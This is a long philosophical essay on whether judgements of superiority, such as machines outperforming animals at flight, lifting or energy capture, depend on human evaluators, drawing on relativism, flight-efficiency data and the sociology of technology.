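# Human Standards and Objective Superiority: Can Intelligence and Excellence Be Judged Independently of Human Evaluators?

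## What does it mean to call superiority local?

To judge one thing superior to another is to rank it higher. People do this when they say that an aircraft outflies a bird, call humans the most intelligent animal, or compare an AI system's test scores with those of people or other AI systems. Critics and prize juries do much the same with novels and buildings. Every such judgement has a *criterion*, the respect in which someone compares the things (speed, energy used, problems solved), and an *evaluator*, whoever chooses the criterion or makes the judgement.

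A sceptic can reply to all of these judgements that the evaluators were human. If people chose the criteria, the sceptic argues, then the winners' superiority is *local*, meaning that they are better by the criteria of one group of evaluators and have no claim to superiority beyond it. A similar idea appears in the claim of the Greek thinker Protagoras that man is the measure of all things. Philosophers now discuss the parts of this idea separately, in work on relativism, scientific objectivity and anthropocentrism (roughly, putting humans at the centre), and much of the difficulty comes from treating those parts as one.

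### The argument in steps

For technology, the sceptic's reasoning goes like this:

1. "Better" needs a criterion. Nothing is better than something else without being better in some respect.
2. People chose every criterion that anyone applies to technology.
3. A verdict under a chosen criterion holds only for those who chose it.
4. So the superiority of human-built things is local.

In round, illustrative numbers, a 50-tonne crane lifts 100 tonnes and a 5-milligram ant lifts 50 milligrams. The crane lifts two billion times as much as the ant, but the ant lifts ten times its own weight and the crane only twice its own. The question of which is the better lifter has no answer until someone names a criterion. Step 1 is only this point, and few people would dispute it.

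Step 2 also looks sound. Builders care about the load because they have to raise steel beams, and a biologist may care about the ratio because it allows a fair comparison between animals of different sizes. People invented both criteria, including the one by which the ant wins, so a criterion's human origin does not guarantee that human products will win. The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, and on what "holds only for" means there.

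### Origin, content and authority

A standard can be human in *origin*, because people wrote it. It can be human in *content*, because it mentions people, as when it requires beating a human score or pleasing a human judge. Or it can be human in *authority*, because it binds only those who share human interests.

Load lifted and load per body weight are human in origin but not in content, since either can be stated and applied without mentioning a person. "How easily a trained operator can set the load down" would be human in content too, because it refers to a person. The question of authority is whether a creature with nothing to build has any reason to care that the crane ranked first.

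Environmental philosophers have had to distinguish valuing by humans from usefulness to humans, because they wanted to say that nature matters for its own sake while admitting that humans are the ones saying it. Callicott's *Intrinsic Value in Nature* tells the story of Edwin Pister, a fishery biologist who fought as far as the United States Supreme Court to save the Devil's Hole pupfish, a thumb-sized desert fish of no use to anglers. When people asked Pister what good the fish was, he learned to answer, "What good are you?" On Callicott's account, "value" is first a verb, so nothing would be valuable without subjects who value things. Yet those subjects can value a fish as an end in itself, whether or not it is useful to them.

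McShane draws a compatible distinction in *Reply to Norton*, where she defines anthropocentrism as the view that anything nonhuman owes all its value to what it does, even indirectly, for the interests of people. Someone can grant that humans do all the valuing and still reject anthropocentrism in this sense. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams similarly distinguishes values that humans merely possess from values that express humanity. He thinks the first kind are human only in a weak sense, since nothing else on the planet has any values to study. The second kind refer to humanity in their content. Human rights, for example, are rights that creatures have because they are human.

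These distinctions reveal a gap in the argument. Step 1 does not depend on standards being human in any sense. Step 2 concerns their origin, while step 3 and the conclusion concern their authority. No step concerns their content, though content probably adds to the argument's appeal, since many familiar standards mention people and it is easy to treat those as typical. To get from step 2 to step 3, the sceptic needs the unstated premise that a standard with a human origin has only human authority. That premise may be true, but the fact that people write standards does not establish it.

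Williams supports part of each side's case. He distinguishes the thought that human activities fail a test of cosmic significance from the thought that no such test exists, and he regards sliding from one to the other as a muddle. A sceptic who calls the crane's superiority *merely* local is open to the same charge, because "merely" suggests that the crane fell short of a higher ranking, which it cannot have done if no such ranking exists. But Williams also holds that, without a cosmic point of view, our activities can matter only from our own, though he allows that we might one day meet other creatures whose view of us we could respect. He argues that people who favour humans need claim only that humans are more important *to us*. Applied to machines, this makes the importance of heavy lifting entirely local, but it does not follow that the weight lifted is local too.

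### Two things "objective" can mean

The sceptic concludes that superiority is local, and usually adds that it is therefore not objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* sets out several conceptions of objectivity, two of which matter here.

On one conception of objectivity, the objective is what holds independently of any mind. A room may feel hot to one person and cold to another, but its temperature doesn't depend on how either of them feels. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called a conception of things freed from every perspective the "view from nowhere". On the other conception, a result is objective if it comes out the same whoever does the judging. The encyclopedia's example is the height of the Eiffel Tower. The statement that the tower is 324 metres tall depends on a unit and on conventions about using instruments, so it isn't a view from nowhere,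 but it doesn't depend on who measures the tower. Similarly, a day in Durham may feel really hot to a local and very cold to a Mexican visitor, but both will accept that it was 21°C.

Agreement of this kind developed over time and depended on choices. Early investigators inferred temperature from the expansion of a fluid, which required an assumption about how expansion varies with temperature. Nobody could check that assumption without a thermometer already known to be right, and thermometers using mercury, air and water gave different readings between the freezing and boiling points. According to Hasok Chang's account, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, investigators looked for the type of thermometer whose individual instruments agreed best with one another, and air thermometers met that standard best. This gave them a reliable instrument, but one that still relied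 on presuppositions.

Lifting is simpler, but it still involves such choices. We have to decide whether the crane's own weight includes its counterweights, and whether an ant that drags a seed along the ground is lifting it. The ratios depend on these decisions, but two people who make the same decisions will get the same ratios. Their choice of units doesn't matter, because 2 and 10 are pure numbers. So the comparison can be objective in the sense of being the same whoever judges, even if people made it only because they were interested in lifting. A sceptic can therefore show that there is no view from nowhere without showing that verdicts vary with the judge.

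### Relative to a criterion, relative to an evaluator

A claim is *criterion-relative* if it is true or false only once someone names a criterion. It is *evaluator-relative* if its truth varies with who judges, even when the criterion stays the same.

One standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* treats a sentence of the form "A is P" as short for "A is P in relation to C", where C is a hidden parameter. On this definition, "the crane is better" becomes "the crane is better in respect of load", and the hidden parameter is a criterion. The entry also lists two dependences, of measured temperature on the scale in use and of justice on local norms. They have the same grammatical form, but normally only the second counts as relativism of the philosophically interesting kind. The entry connects this with the fact that the parameter in such cases often involves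 people, their beliefs or their cultures.

We can test whether a ranking depends only on the criterion or also on the evaluator by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the judge. If a builder, a biologist and a visitor from another planet compare the crane and the ant by load, any of them who does not rank the crane first has made a mistake, so this ranking does not depend on the evaluator. If they compare the two by elegance, they may agree on the criterion, look equally carefully and still disagree. Relativists call this a faultless disagreement, meaning that neither side is mistaken. Their opponents doubt that such disagreements exist, since disagreeing with someone ordinarily involves thinking that person mistaken. A ranking by elegance may therefore depend on the evaluator, but this is disputed.

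The sceptic can fall back on the choice of criterion, which may well vary with the evaluator. An admirer of ants and an admirer of cranes can agree that the crane leads on load and the ant on load per body weight, and still argue about which is the better lifter. Their remaining disagreement must be about which criterion to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar puzzle, raised by Jussi Suikkanen, about utilitarians and Kantians, who can agree on what each moral framework implies about pushing one man to his death to save five others but still seem to disagree about whether to push him.

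Step 3 can be read in at least three ways. It may mean that the verdict is *true* only for those who chose the criterion, so the same judgement could be false for someone else. Philosophers call this strong relativism, and it is hard to believe about loads. It may mean that others cannot *state* the verdict because they lack the concepts, which is weak relativism. An ant has no concept of a tonne, but that doesn't make it false for ants that the crane lifts 100 tonnes. Or it may mean that the verdict *matters* only to those who chose the criterion, which is quite plausible and much less alarming.

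### The claim applied to intelligence

Lifting is an easy case for the sceptic's opponents because everyone knows what a load is. Intelligence is a harder case, and in *What is intelligent life?* the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam make a strong case that the sceptic is right about it. They argue that intelligence is a label rather than a measurable thing in the world, and that people have applied it to a jumble of independent traits that helped human ancestors survive, including planning, communication, tool use, coordination and pattern recognition.

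Part of their case is that the traits appeared at different times. The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, some 7 million years ago, already used tools. Sharp stone tools followed around 3.4 million years ago, speech of some kind between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, and writing only within the past 10,000 years. The traits now occur together almost exclusively in modern humans, so a person who sees one in a human can safely expect the others. That expectation fails for sea otters, because an otter that uses tools need not be able to count or to recognise itself in a mirror. They therefore claim that "intelligence" is primarily a synonym for humanness, and that other animals are judged by rules that humans set and already excel at. In the terms used above, the standard is human in content as well as in origin.

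The other part of the case is psychological. Human ancestors benefited from noticing when a neighbour dealt with a problem, such as a leopard, in a way they had not foreseen. On this view, people attribute intelligence when an outcome is better than they predicted, and stop attributing it once they can explain how it was achieved. Desmond and Haslam point to California ground squirrels, which chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent. Observers find this clever, but not the same squirrels' habit of freezing in front of cars, although freezing is also a fixed response that usually protects them from predators. Desmond and Haslam conclude that the difference lies in the observer. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real, but only for someone standing at the right angle to the sun and the rain.

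The two parts support different conclusions. The history, if it is right, is evidence against treating intelligence as one quantity, but each trait in the jumble could still be measured. The psychology concerns when people *apply* the word, and the squirrels are good evidence that they apply it inconsistently. It is less clear that the examples make the underlying abilities relative to anyone's expectations. Desmond and Haslam themselves describe the squirrel's freezing as hardwired, and they present this as a fact about squirrels. Their discussion of *Portia*, a jumping spider, strongly supports the opposing view that abilities do not depend on expectations. The spider plans a roundabout route to its prey and follows that route even after losing sight of the target. The discovery surprised people, they write, but it did not change what the spiders had already been doing.

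### The ruler and the length

The opponent argues that choosing a standard does not determine how things measure up to it. People decided to compare lifters by load, but that decision did not settle which lifter would win. A crane whose cable snaps at 20 tonnes fails by its own maker's criterion, whatever the maker hoped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sociologist Max Weber similarly held that social scientists' values determine which questions they find worth asking, but that a correct answer is "valid for all who seek the truth". Saylor Academy, an online course provider, quotes the environmental philosopher Rolston making a related point, that humans do the measuring even when they measure what things are in themselves.

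The sceptic can answer that this works for rulers because length is a single quantity that existed before anyone measured it. Other measures have judgements of worth built into them. A consumer-price index, an example the encyclopedia credits to Julian Reiss, assumes that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her, which is a contested ethical claim. If intelligence is a collection of separate traits, then whoever builds a scale for it has to decide which traits to include and how much each counts, and those decisions can change who comes first. The ruler reply seems to hold for the narrow question of whether *Portia* can plan a route out of sight of its prey. Whether it also holds for how intelligent the spider is depends on whether intelligence is a single quantity, as length is.

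## Do machines outperform living things, and by which measures?

The crane and ant example used invented round numbers, but flight has real measurements, which are messier. AI Impacts (2020), a group that researches the future of AI, compared animals with aircraft to see how human engineers and evolution fare on a problem both have solved. The group wanted to inform expectations about artificial minds, but its figures can also be used to test the everyday claim that aircraft fly better than birds.

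### Two measures of efficient flight

AI Impacts compared flyers by two measures. The first is distance per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule. The second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, so that moving a heavier body counts for more.

The Boeing 747-400 illustrates the calculation. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of Boeing 747-400*, started from a fuel use of 10.77 kg per kilometre and an energy content of 44 megajoules per kilogram. Flying a kilometre takes 474 megajoules, which gives 0.0021 metres per kilojoule. The aircraft weighs 183,523 kg empty and up to 396,893 kg at take-off, and Fernandez did not know which weight in that range the fuel figure applied to. Multiplying by the lowest and highest weights gives 0.39 to 0.83 kilogram-metres per joule.

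*Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (Fernandez, 2020) divides the bird's average ground speed, 12 metres per second, by the energy its body burns in flight, about 0.05 kilojoules per second, which gives 240 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying this by an adult's mass, 5.9 to 12.7 kg, gives the second score, 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule.

The comparison also included the monarch butterfly and two record-setting machines. The Gossamer Albatross was a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel in 1979, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm was a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic in 2003 on less than a gallon of fuel.

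| Flyer | Mass | Distance per energy (m/kJ) | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.6 g | 100,000–600,000 | 0.065–0.36 |
| Wandering albatross | 5.9–12.7 kg | 240 | 1.4–3.0 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 2.7–5.0 kg | 32 | 0.086–0.16 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 100 kg | 2.0–4.6 | 0.19–0.46 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 184–397 tonnes | 0.0021 | 0.39–0.83 |

The first version of AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) ranked an animal first both on distance flown per kilojoule and on efficiency with mass taken into account. The butterfly flew 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per kilojoule as the model aircraft, and the albatross was 2 to 8 times as efficient as the 747 once mass was counted. In *Flights of wonder*, the project's editor summed up the result as "Evolution mostly won." However, the 747 rose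 from last place on distance per kilojoule to second when mass was counted.

The physics of gliding explains why. A gliding aircraft loses height, and to stay level its engines have to supply the energy that it would otherwise lose by sinking. UBC's *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, a physics page from the University of British Columbia, works this out for an airliner that glides 20 metres forward for each metre it drops. The cost is *g*/20, or about 0.5 joules to move one kilogram one metre, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If *L* is the glide ratio and *η* is the share of the fuel's energy that ends up pushing the aircraft forward, then

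mass × distance / energy = *Lη* / *g*

The right-hand side of the formula does not include the flyer's mass. With a glide ratio of 17 and an engine efficiency of one third, the figures for a 747 in UBC's *Air Transport*, the formula gives about 0.58, well inside Fernandez's range. Distance per energy is the same quantity divided by mass, which gives a monarch an enormous advantage, since even an empty 747 weighs about 300 million times as much.

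### What counts as energy used

By the same formula, a bird that glided as well as an airliner and had perfectly efficient muscles would score only about 2, and real muscles waste most of the energy they burn. The albatross's score of 1.4 to 3.0 therefore suggests that it has another source of energy, which is the wind. *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* (Maywar, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) states that the motion of the surrounding air profoundly affects how much energy flight takes, but AI Impacts did not count the energy the bird drew from the wind. That omission is reasonable when estimating how much an albatross must eat, because wind energy doesn't come from food, but not when measuring how efficient its body is as a flying machine.

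The butterfly's figures are much less certain. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) calls them "very rough estimates", and they rely on a metabolic rate from a different species. The high estimate assumes that the butterfly soars 85% of the time and cruises for the rest, while the low one assumes that it spends half its time in the most strenuous flapping. This difference matters because flapping uses about 24 to 31 times as much energy as gliding in monarchs, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*. The butterfly's lead on distance per energy is still large enough to withstand a sixfold uncertainty, but the albatross's lead of 2 to 8 times is much less secure.

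The figures for machines are also uncertain. *Energy efficiency of MacCready Gossamer Albatross* (Fernandez, 2020) relies on a guess that the pilot of the pedalled aircraft produced between 200 and 318 watts. *Energy efficiency of The Spirit of Butt's Farm* (Fernandez, 2020) uses the energy content of naphtha to approximate that of the model aircraft's lantern fuel. AI Impacts chose its entries informally, found no data on microdrones, and considers the comparison weak evidence about what engineers or evolution could achieve.

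In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr S to its comparison, which reversed one of its two conclusions. The Zephyr S is an unmanned aircraft that runs entirely on solar power and can stay up for months, according to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*. AI Impacts gives it 1,490 metres per kilojoule, still roughly 200 times less than the butterfly, but 111.7 kilogram-metres per joule, far more than the albatross. AI Impacts concluded in the update that "engineers beat evolution" on the second measure.

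AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) gets that score of 111.7 by dividing a flight of 56,000 km by the energy in a single full charge of the aircraft's batteries, about 37,600 kilojoules. But the Zephyr recharges its batteries from the sun as it flies, and the calculation leaves that energy out. Even with perfect motors, an aircraft would need a glide ratio of about 1,100 to score 111.7, and no aircraft comes near that. The score also has no upper limit, because every extra day in the air adds distance to the calculation but no energy. For the albatross, AI Impacts counted all the energy the bird's body burned, including energy from food caught on the way.

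We can roughly correct the score by assuming that the Zephyr drains one full charge every night. AI Impacts gives the flight as 26 days, which would lower the score to about 4.3, still ahead of the albatross. However, the US Army announcement that AI Impacts quotes gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days, and 26 days was the previous record. UST Media, a trade publisher, also reports more than 1,500 hours. With 62 nights, the score is about 1.8, inside the albatross's range. A full discharge every night may be too high an estimate, but the correction also leaves out the solar power that the motors use directly during the day. The winner therefore depends on whether we divide by one battery charge or by all the energy spent. These are two different criteria, and each has a definite answer even where the data are too poor for us to find it.

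### Speed, cargo, turning and repair

AI Impacts lists many aspects of flight that it did not measure, including turning, hovering, landing and taking off. Speed is easy to add. A 747 cruises at roughly 250 metres per second, while the fastest ground speed Fernandez found for an albatross was about 24. But the Zephyr averaged only about 10 metres per second over its 1,500 hours, slower than the albatross.

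No living thing rivals the 747 on payload. Life Itself's *Planes* says it carries 416 passengers 14,200 km on 240,000 litres of fuel. Assuming each passenger weighs 100 kg with luggage, the aircraft delivers about 0.07 kilogram-metres of passenger per joule. That is roughly a tenth of its score in the table, because most of the mass a 747 moves is its own structure and fuel. AI Impacts' second criterion counts a flyer's own body as cargo. This makes sense for an albatross, which flies to get itself somewhere, but less sense for an airliner, since an airline earns nothing by moving an empty aircraft.

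The airliner ranks first on speed, but that same speed ranks it last on tightness of turn. In a level turn banked at 45 degrees, the radius is the square of the speed divided by *g*. This gives about 6.4 km for the airliner at 250 metres per second and about 15 metres for the albatross at 12 metres per second.

Living things also maintain themselves. In The Irish Times' *A natural challenge to human designs*, the biochemist William Reville discusses Steven Vogel's book comparing natural and human design, *Cats' Paws and Catapults*. Reville points out that a body constantly breaks down and replaces its own structure, so scarcely any of its atoms were there a year ago, while a machine gradually wears out. Airforce Technology reports that one Zephyr S crashed in severe weather in 2019 and that another broke up in flight in 2020. Albatrosses also reproduce, which no aircraft has ever done.

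| Criterion | Leader | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per energy | Monarch butterfly | At least 100,000 m/kJ; best machine 1,490 |
| Mass × distance per energy | Zephyr S on one battery charge; unclear if recharging counts | 111.7 or about 1.8 kg·m/J; albatross 1.4–3.0 |
| Speed | Boeing 747 | About 250 m/s; albatross at most about 24 |
| Payload | Boeing 747 | 416 passengers |
| Distance without landing | Zephyr S | 56,000 km; the 747 and the record bird are about level at 11,400 km |
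| Tightness of turn | Albatross over 747 | About 15 m against 6.4 km at the same bank |
| Hovering | Not settled here | AI Impacts took no measurements |
| Self-repair | Living things | Bodies replace their own material |
| Reproduction | Living things | No aircraft does it |

Physics explains why the 747 and the record-holding bird have nearly the same range. UBC calculates range by multiplying four quantities: the energy in a kilogram of fuel divided by *g*, the glide ratio, the engine efficiency, and the share of take-off weight that is fuel. This gives 11,400 km for the 747, and UBC attributes the bird's similar record to the same factors.

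Combining the measures in this table into an overall score would require deciding how to weigh speed against reproduction, which is a separate problem. But whatever the evaluator prefers, the 747 ranks first for speed and produces no offspring.

### Solar panels and leaves

Solar panels and leaves both collect energy from sunlight. *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement* (Blankenship et al., 2011) traces much of the confusion about which does it better to different definitions of efficiency. Manufacturers rate a panel by its electrical output at the moment of strongest sunlight. Plant scientists usually compare the energy in a year's harvest with the sunlight that fell on the same ground during that year.

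If we count electricity, the commercial silicon panels of 2011 converted about 18% of peak sunlight and a leaf supplied none. If we count stored fuel, the panel has further work to do. Blankenship and colleagues imagined using its electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They chose this reaction because it needs almost exactly as much energy as photosynthesis stores, 1.23 electronvolts against 1.24. Averaging over a year multiplies the panel's efficiency by about 0.95, and the equipment that splits the water multiplies it by about 0.8:

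0.18 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.14

Mismatched voltages between the panels and this equipment reduce the result further, to 10 or 11%. Crop plants typically store no more than 1% of the year's sunlight, so the panels are still about ten times as efficient.

The comparison also depends on the period measured. During rapid growth, crops reach 3.5 or 4.3%, depending on which of two kinds of photosynthesis they use, which brings them within a factor of 2 or 3 of the panel. If each is measured against its theoretical limit, the ranking depends on which limit is used. These crops reach 70 to 75% of the limit that Blankenship and colleagues calculate for them, while an 18% panel reaches 56% of its 32% limit. But the crop limit already allows for known losses such as respiration, and the panel limit is an ideal. Against the ideal limit for photosynthesis, about 12%, the crops reach at most 36%, which puts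 the panel ahead.

Other criteria favour the leaf. It makes complex organic compounds from carbon dioxide, which no panel could match, and it is part of an organism that reproduces. *Shedding Light on Solar Fuel Efficiencies* (2011), a published reply, objects that a "single figure of merit" can hide important considerations and lead people to pick winners too early. Blankenship and colleagues had partly anticipated this by limiting their comparison to conversion efficiency and warning that the most efficient technology may not be the best choice once land, water, cost and other factors are considered. The objection is a good reason not to call the panel better overall, but it doesn't change the efficiency figures of 10% and 1%.

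### Whose goals set the task?

One argument about AI tries to avoid these complications by judging each machine according to its own purpose. It has six assumptions:

1. Over the last hundred years, humans have built systems to achieve certain goals. These systems are technology.
2. Some technology is much better at "the goals it's intended to achieve" than its closest biological counterpart. Freight vehicles, for example, move more freight further and faster than animals do.
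3. Evolution would have needed millennia to produce equally capable systems.
4. Human intelligence is the main reason that this technology exists.
5. Technology could in principle do what human intelligence does when it develops technology.
6. Technology of that kind would be much better at developing technology than humans are.

Someone who is almost certain of the first two, 99% confident in the third and fifth, 90% in the fourth and 95% in the sixth can multiply these figures to get about 84% confidence that humans could in principle build systems much better than themselves at developing technology.

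Critics dispute the second assumption, arguing that only matched tasks allow a fair comparison. They would compare a bird with a machine that carries the same weight, but see little point in comparing a train full of hard disks with a satellite link, even if the train moves more data. They also suggest that nature may still be ahead in bat echolocation, photosynthesis and human walking. Defenders of the argument think machines will probably overtake nature in these cases too, and for photosynthesis, Blankenship and colleagues' figures on stored solar fuel already support them.

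The second assumption is easy to satisfy because it judges by a task the machine was built for. A lorry beats a horse at hauling freight, which is what lorries are designed to do and not something horses evolved to do. If the task were instead finding squid and feeding a chick, an albatross would beat an aircraft just as easily.

Matching tasks removes some of this unfairness, and AI Impacts' figures show how much difference it can make. The machine in the table above closest in weight to an albatross is the model aircraft, and the bird's mass-distance score is about 9 to 35 times higher, compared with only 2 to 8 times higher than the 747's. But matching also makes some comparisons impossible. AI Impacts had no machine near the monarch's 0.6 grams, and no bird comes near the 747's 184 tonnes. Insisting on matched weights therefore means ignoring a real difference between machines and birds,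 which is that only machines can carry 416 people across an ocean.

Guzey's satire *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* treats birds as the only "general flight" machines and judges aircraft by whether they can do what birds do. It concludes that pigeons and hawks have nothing to fear for their jobs. Its examples include that birds flap faster than any aircraft, that an eagle can throw a goat off a cliff, which no plane has done even in a demonstration, and that a cuckoo chick can push its rivals' eggs out of a nest. The essay concedes that this might seem to have nothing to do with flight, but dismisses the complaint as missing the forest for the trees.

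The joke works because many of the individual comparisons are fair, such as the point that planes don't catch goats. The contest is rigged because every criterion describes something birds already do, while height and speed are dismissed as arbitrary benchmarks. Someone could rig it the other way by listing only speed, altitude and tonnage. A useful test is whether the person who proposed a criterion would keep it if the other side won. AI Impacts passes because it published its criteria along with results that favoured the animals, and kept both after a new entry changed the result.

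The satire also claims that birds use orders of magnitude less energy than planes to lift the same mass. Guzey warns that the language model GPT-3 wrote parts of the essay and that the essay may contain untrue facts. The first version of AI Impacts' comparison put the best bird ahead of the best plane by less than one order of magnitude, so the claim looks false for the flyers compared. This objection relies on measured energy use, whereas we can object to flapping speed as a criterion because it is irrelevant to most purposes.

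### Why engineers can beat evolution

It may seem surprising that engineers ever outperform evolution, which has had far more time. Reville quotes Aristotle's view that if one way is better than another, it is sure to be nature's. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) treat this intuition as a serious challenge in their study of human enhancement. For any proposed improvement, they ask why we have not already evolved to have it. They find three kinds of good answer, all of which also help to explain the results for machines.

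One reason is that the tradeoffs have changed. The human brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so a more active brain would have raised the risk of starvation when food was scarce. Now that food is plentiful, an enhancement that burned more calories might be worth having. Aircraft benefit from a similar change because they don't have to find their own fuel, as birds do. People extract, refine and deliver the 240,000 litres that a 747 takes on.

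Another answer is that evolution works under restrictions. It can't make diamond teeth or a titanium skeleton, because the chemistry of living cells is too weak to build them. It can also get stuck with a flawed organ. The human appendix is liable to infection, but evolution may have kept it because a slightly smaller one is even more so. Evolution is also slow, since a recessive gene that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or some 230,000 years, to spread from one in ten thousand people to half the population. Vogel's examples, as Reville reports them, also fit here. Nature has little or nothing like a wheel on an axle, a metal frame or a long rope of short fibres. It also lacks engines that exploit a temperature difference, because no part of an organism is much hotter than another. The roughness of the ground, which some people give as the reason for the missing wheel,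 doesn't explain why fish and birds lack propellers.

For the sceptic, the most important answer is what Bostrom and Sandberg call *value discordance*. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people often want something else. Many people who use contraception consider it an improvement, even though it leaves them with fewer descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre technician who could never have designed a BMW but can convert a new one into a crude device that collects more rain than the car did. Outperforming evolution on a criterion it never selected for is therefore weak evidence that engineers are more skilful than evolution.

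Blankenship and colleagues note that wild plants evolved to reproduce, and that breeders have selected crops for particular qualities of the harvest. Neither process selected leaves for the share of sunlight that ends up as fuel, the measure on which the solar panel leads by a factor of ten. AI Impacts likewise notes that an albatross's body has many functions besides flying far on little energy, and that the Gossamer Albatross aircraft had to carry a human.

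What people want often explains why a criterion interests them, but it doesn't explain the results, since people also wrote the two efficiency criteria on which animals came first in 2020. Value discordance therefore doesn't prove, as a sceptic could argue, that machines come out ahead only because people score them on what people want. Nor does the fact that people write the criteria show that they decide the results. The 747 is faster than the albatross but can't turn as tightly, and, as with the crane and the ant, neither result depends on who does the judging. Whether survival and reproduction provide a standard that nobody had to choose is a separate question.

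## Who decides whether a technology works?

Comparing an airliner with an albatross assumes that the airliner works. Some sociologists of technology think a machine counts as a success because certain groups of people have accepted it. They therefore reject the explanation that airlines bought the airliner because it worked well. If they are right, human judgement helps determine whether a machine works, as well as which criteria are used to compare it with others.

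In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) set out the approach known as the social construction of technology. They took its main rule from the sociology of science, where some researchers explain true and false beliefs in the same way. These researchers look for social causes of the belief in X-rays, which exist, and of the belief in N-rays, which do not. Pinch and Bijker wanted to treat successful and failed machines the same way, so historians must explain a machine's success and may not use it as the explanation.

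One of their examples is Bakelite, an early synthetic resin. For about ten years after the process became public in 1909, hardly anyone regarded it as a marvel, and the market prospects for synthetic plastics grew worse during the First World War. In 1918 the dumping of wartime stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid. Cheaper phenol didn't change the resin's properties, so those properties alone cannot explain when it succeeded. Many histories of plastics nevertheless begin with Bakelite's technical merits, as though these made its success inevitable.

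### The high-wheeled bicycle

Pinch and Bijker use three concepts. A *relevant social group* is a set of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact (a made object). *Interpretive flexibility* means that groups can understand the same artefact differently, and that designers can build it in more than one way. *Closure* comes when the relevant groups see the artefact's problems as solved and the controversy ends.

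Their main case is the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a later summary of the method, includes producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists" among the groups concerned with the high-wheeled bicycle, or penny-farthing, of the 1870s. The anti-cyclists threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. Women were not supposed to ride high-wheelers. In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church on a Sunday.

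Young athletic men saw the high-wheeler as a fast and virile machine. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so at a given pedalling rate only a bigger wheel would make it go faster. Each turn of the pedals moved the rider forward by the wheel's circumference. For the 56-inch wheel of the 1892 Rudge Ordinary, that is about 4.5 metres, which gives 16 km/h at sixty turns a minute. A 40-inch wheel would give about 11.5 km/h at the same pedalling rate.

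Women and older men considered the same high-wheeled bicycle unsafe. The rider sat almost directly above the centre of the big wheel, so a brick or large stone in the road could stop the wheel and throw him over the handlebars. Designers who took this problem seriously lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back and sloped the fork. Pinch and Bijker conclude that the high-wheeler was two machines, a "macho machine" that led to larger wheels and an "unsafe machine" that led to smaller ones.

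The two groups wanted different things from a bicycle, but they may not have disagreed about how the high-wheeler behaved. Pinch and Bijker quote a former enthusiast who admitted that only comparatively young and athletic men could ride it. He and a nervous beginner could agree about its speed and the risk of falling, and differ only over how much each mattered. Their verdicts would then be criterion-relative, and the history would show that social groups influenced which criteria designers tried to meet.

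Pinch and Bijker also warn against judging early bicycles by what came later. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 failed commercially, while manufacturers sold some of the safer versions of the high-wheeler. The usual history nonetheless treats the Bicyclette as an important step towards the modern bicycle and the safer high-wheelers as amusing dead ends. Nobody in 1880 could have known which of these designs would later be seen as progress.

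### The air tyre

Low-wheeled bicycles shook their riders badly, and Dunlop and other supporters of the air tyre first presented it as a cure for vibration. One early description recommended it for light vehicles on rough roads, including invalid chairs and ambulances. Many engineers disliked it. A report on the Stanley Exhibition of Cycles warned that air tyres would be hard to keep inflated and would slip on mud, and predicted that their ugliness alone would keep them out of general use. Its writer admitted he had not tried them. The public laughed at the "sausage tyre", and sporting cyclists on high-wheelers did not consider vibration a problem.

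Then someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. The crowd laughed when it first appeared on the track and was astonished when it beat all its rivals. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a large head start against low-wheelers with air tyres, and before long no serious racer would use anything else. Sporting cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, rather than as a cure for vibration. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem.

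They add that this outcome was not logically necessary. People could have argued that speed was not a bicycle's most important quality, or that a race track was a poor test of speed on ordinary roads. Another group could have kept preferring sprung frames, which manufacturers still sold in 1896 as a remedy for vibration.

But the race also counts against the view that acceptance always comes first. The tyre won while the spectators still expected it to fail. The handicappers gave the high-wheelers a head start because those bicycles were losing, and a change in public opinion alone would not have made them faster. Racing cyclists had decided that speed mattered, but their decision did not determine which bicycle was faster.

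### What "working" means

The 1984 paper is mostly about why artefacts *succeed*. Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* cites Bijker's 1995 work for a stronger thesis about why they *work*. On this thesis, a machine works because relevant social groups have accepted it, rather than being accepted because it works. This can mean several things.

It may be a rule of method. A historian explaining why people accepted the air tyre should not just say that it worked, because that leaves out what they wanted it for and how they came to believe it would meet that need. This is good advice, and the tyre's physical properties can still be part of the answer.

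The thesis may also be about causes. Once people accept a design, manufacturers improve it, mechanics learn to repair it and towns may even build roads to suit it. A popular bicycle can therefore come to work better than a rival that nobody developed further, even if the rival was slightly better at first. In this sense working can result from acceptance, but it doesn't follow that the first version owed all its performance to acceptance.

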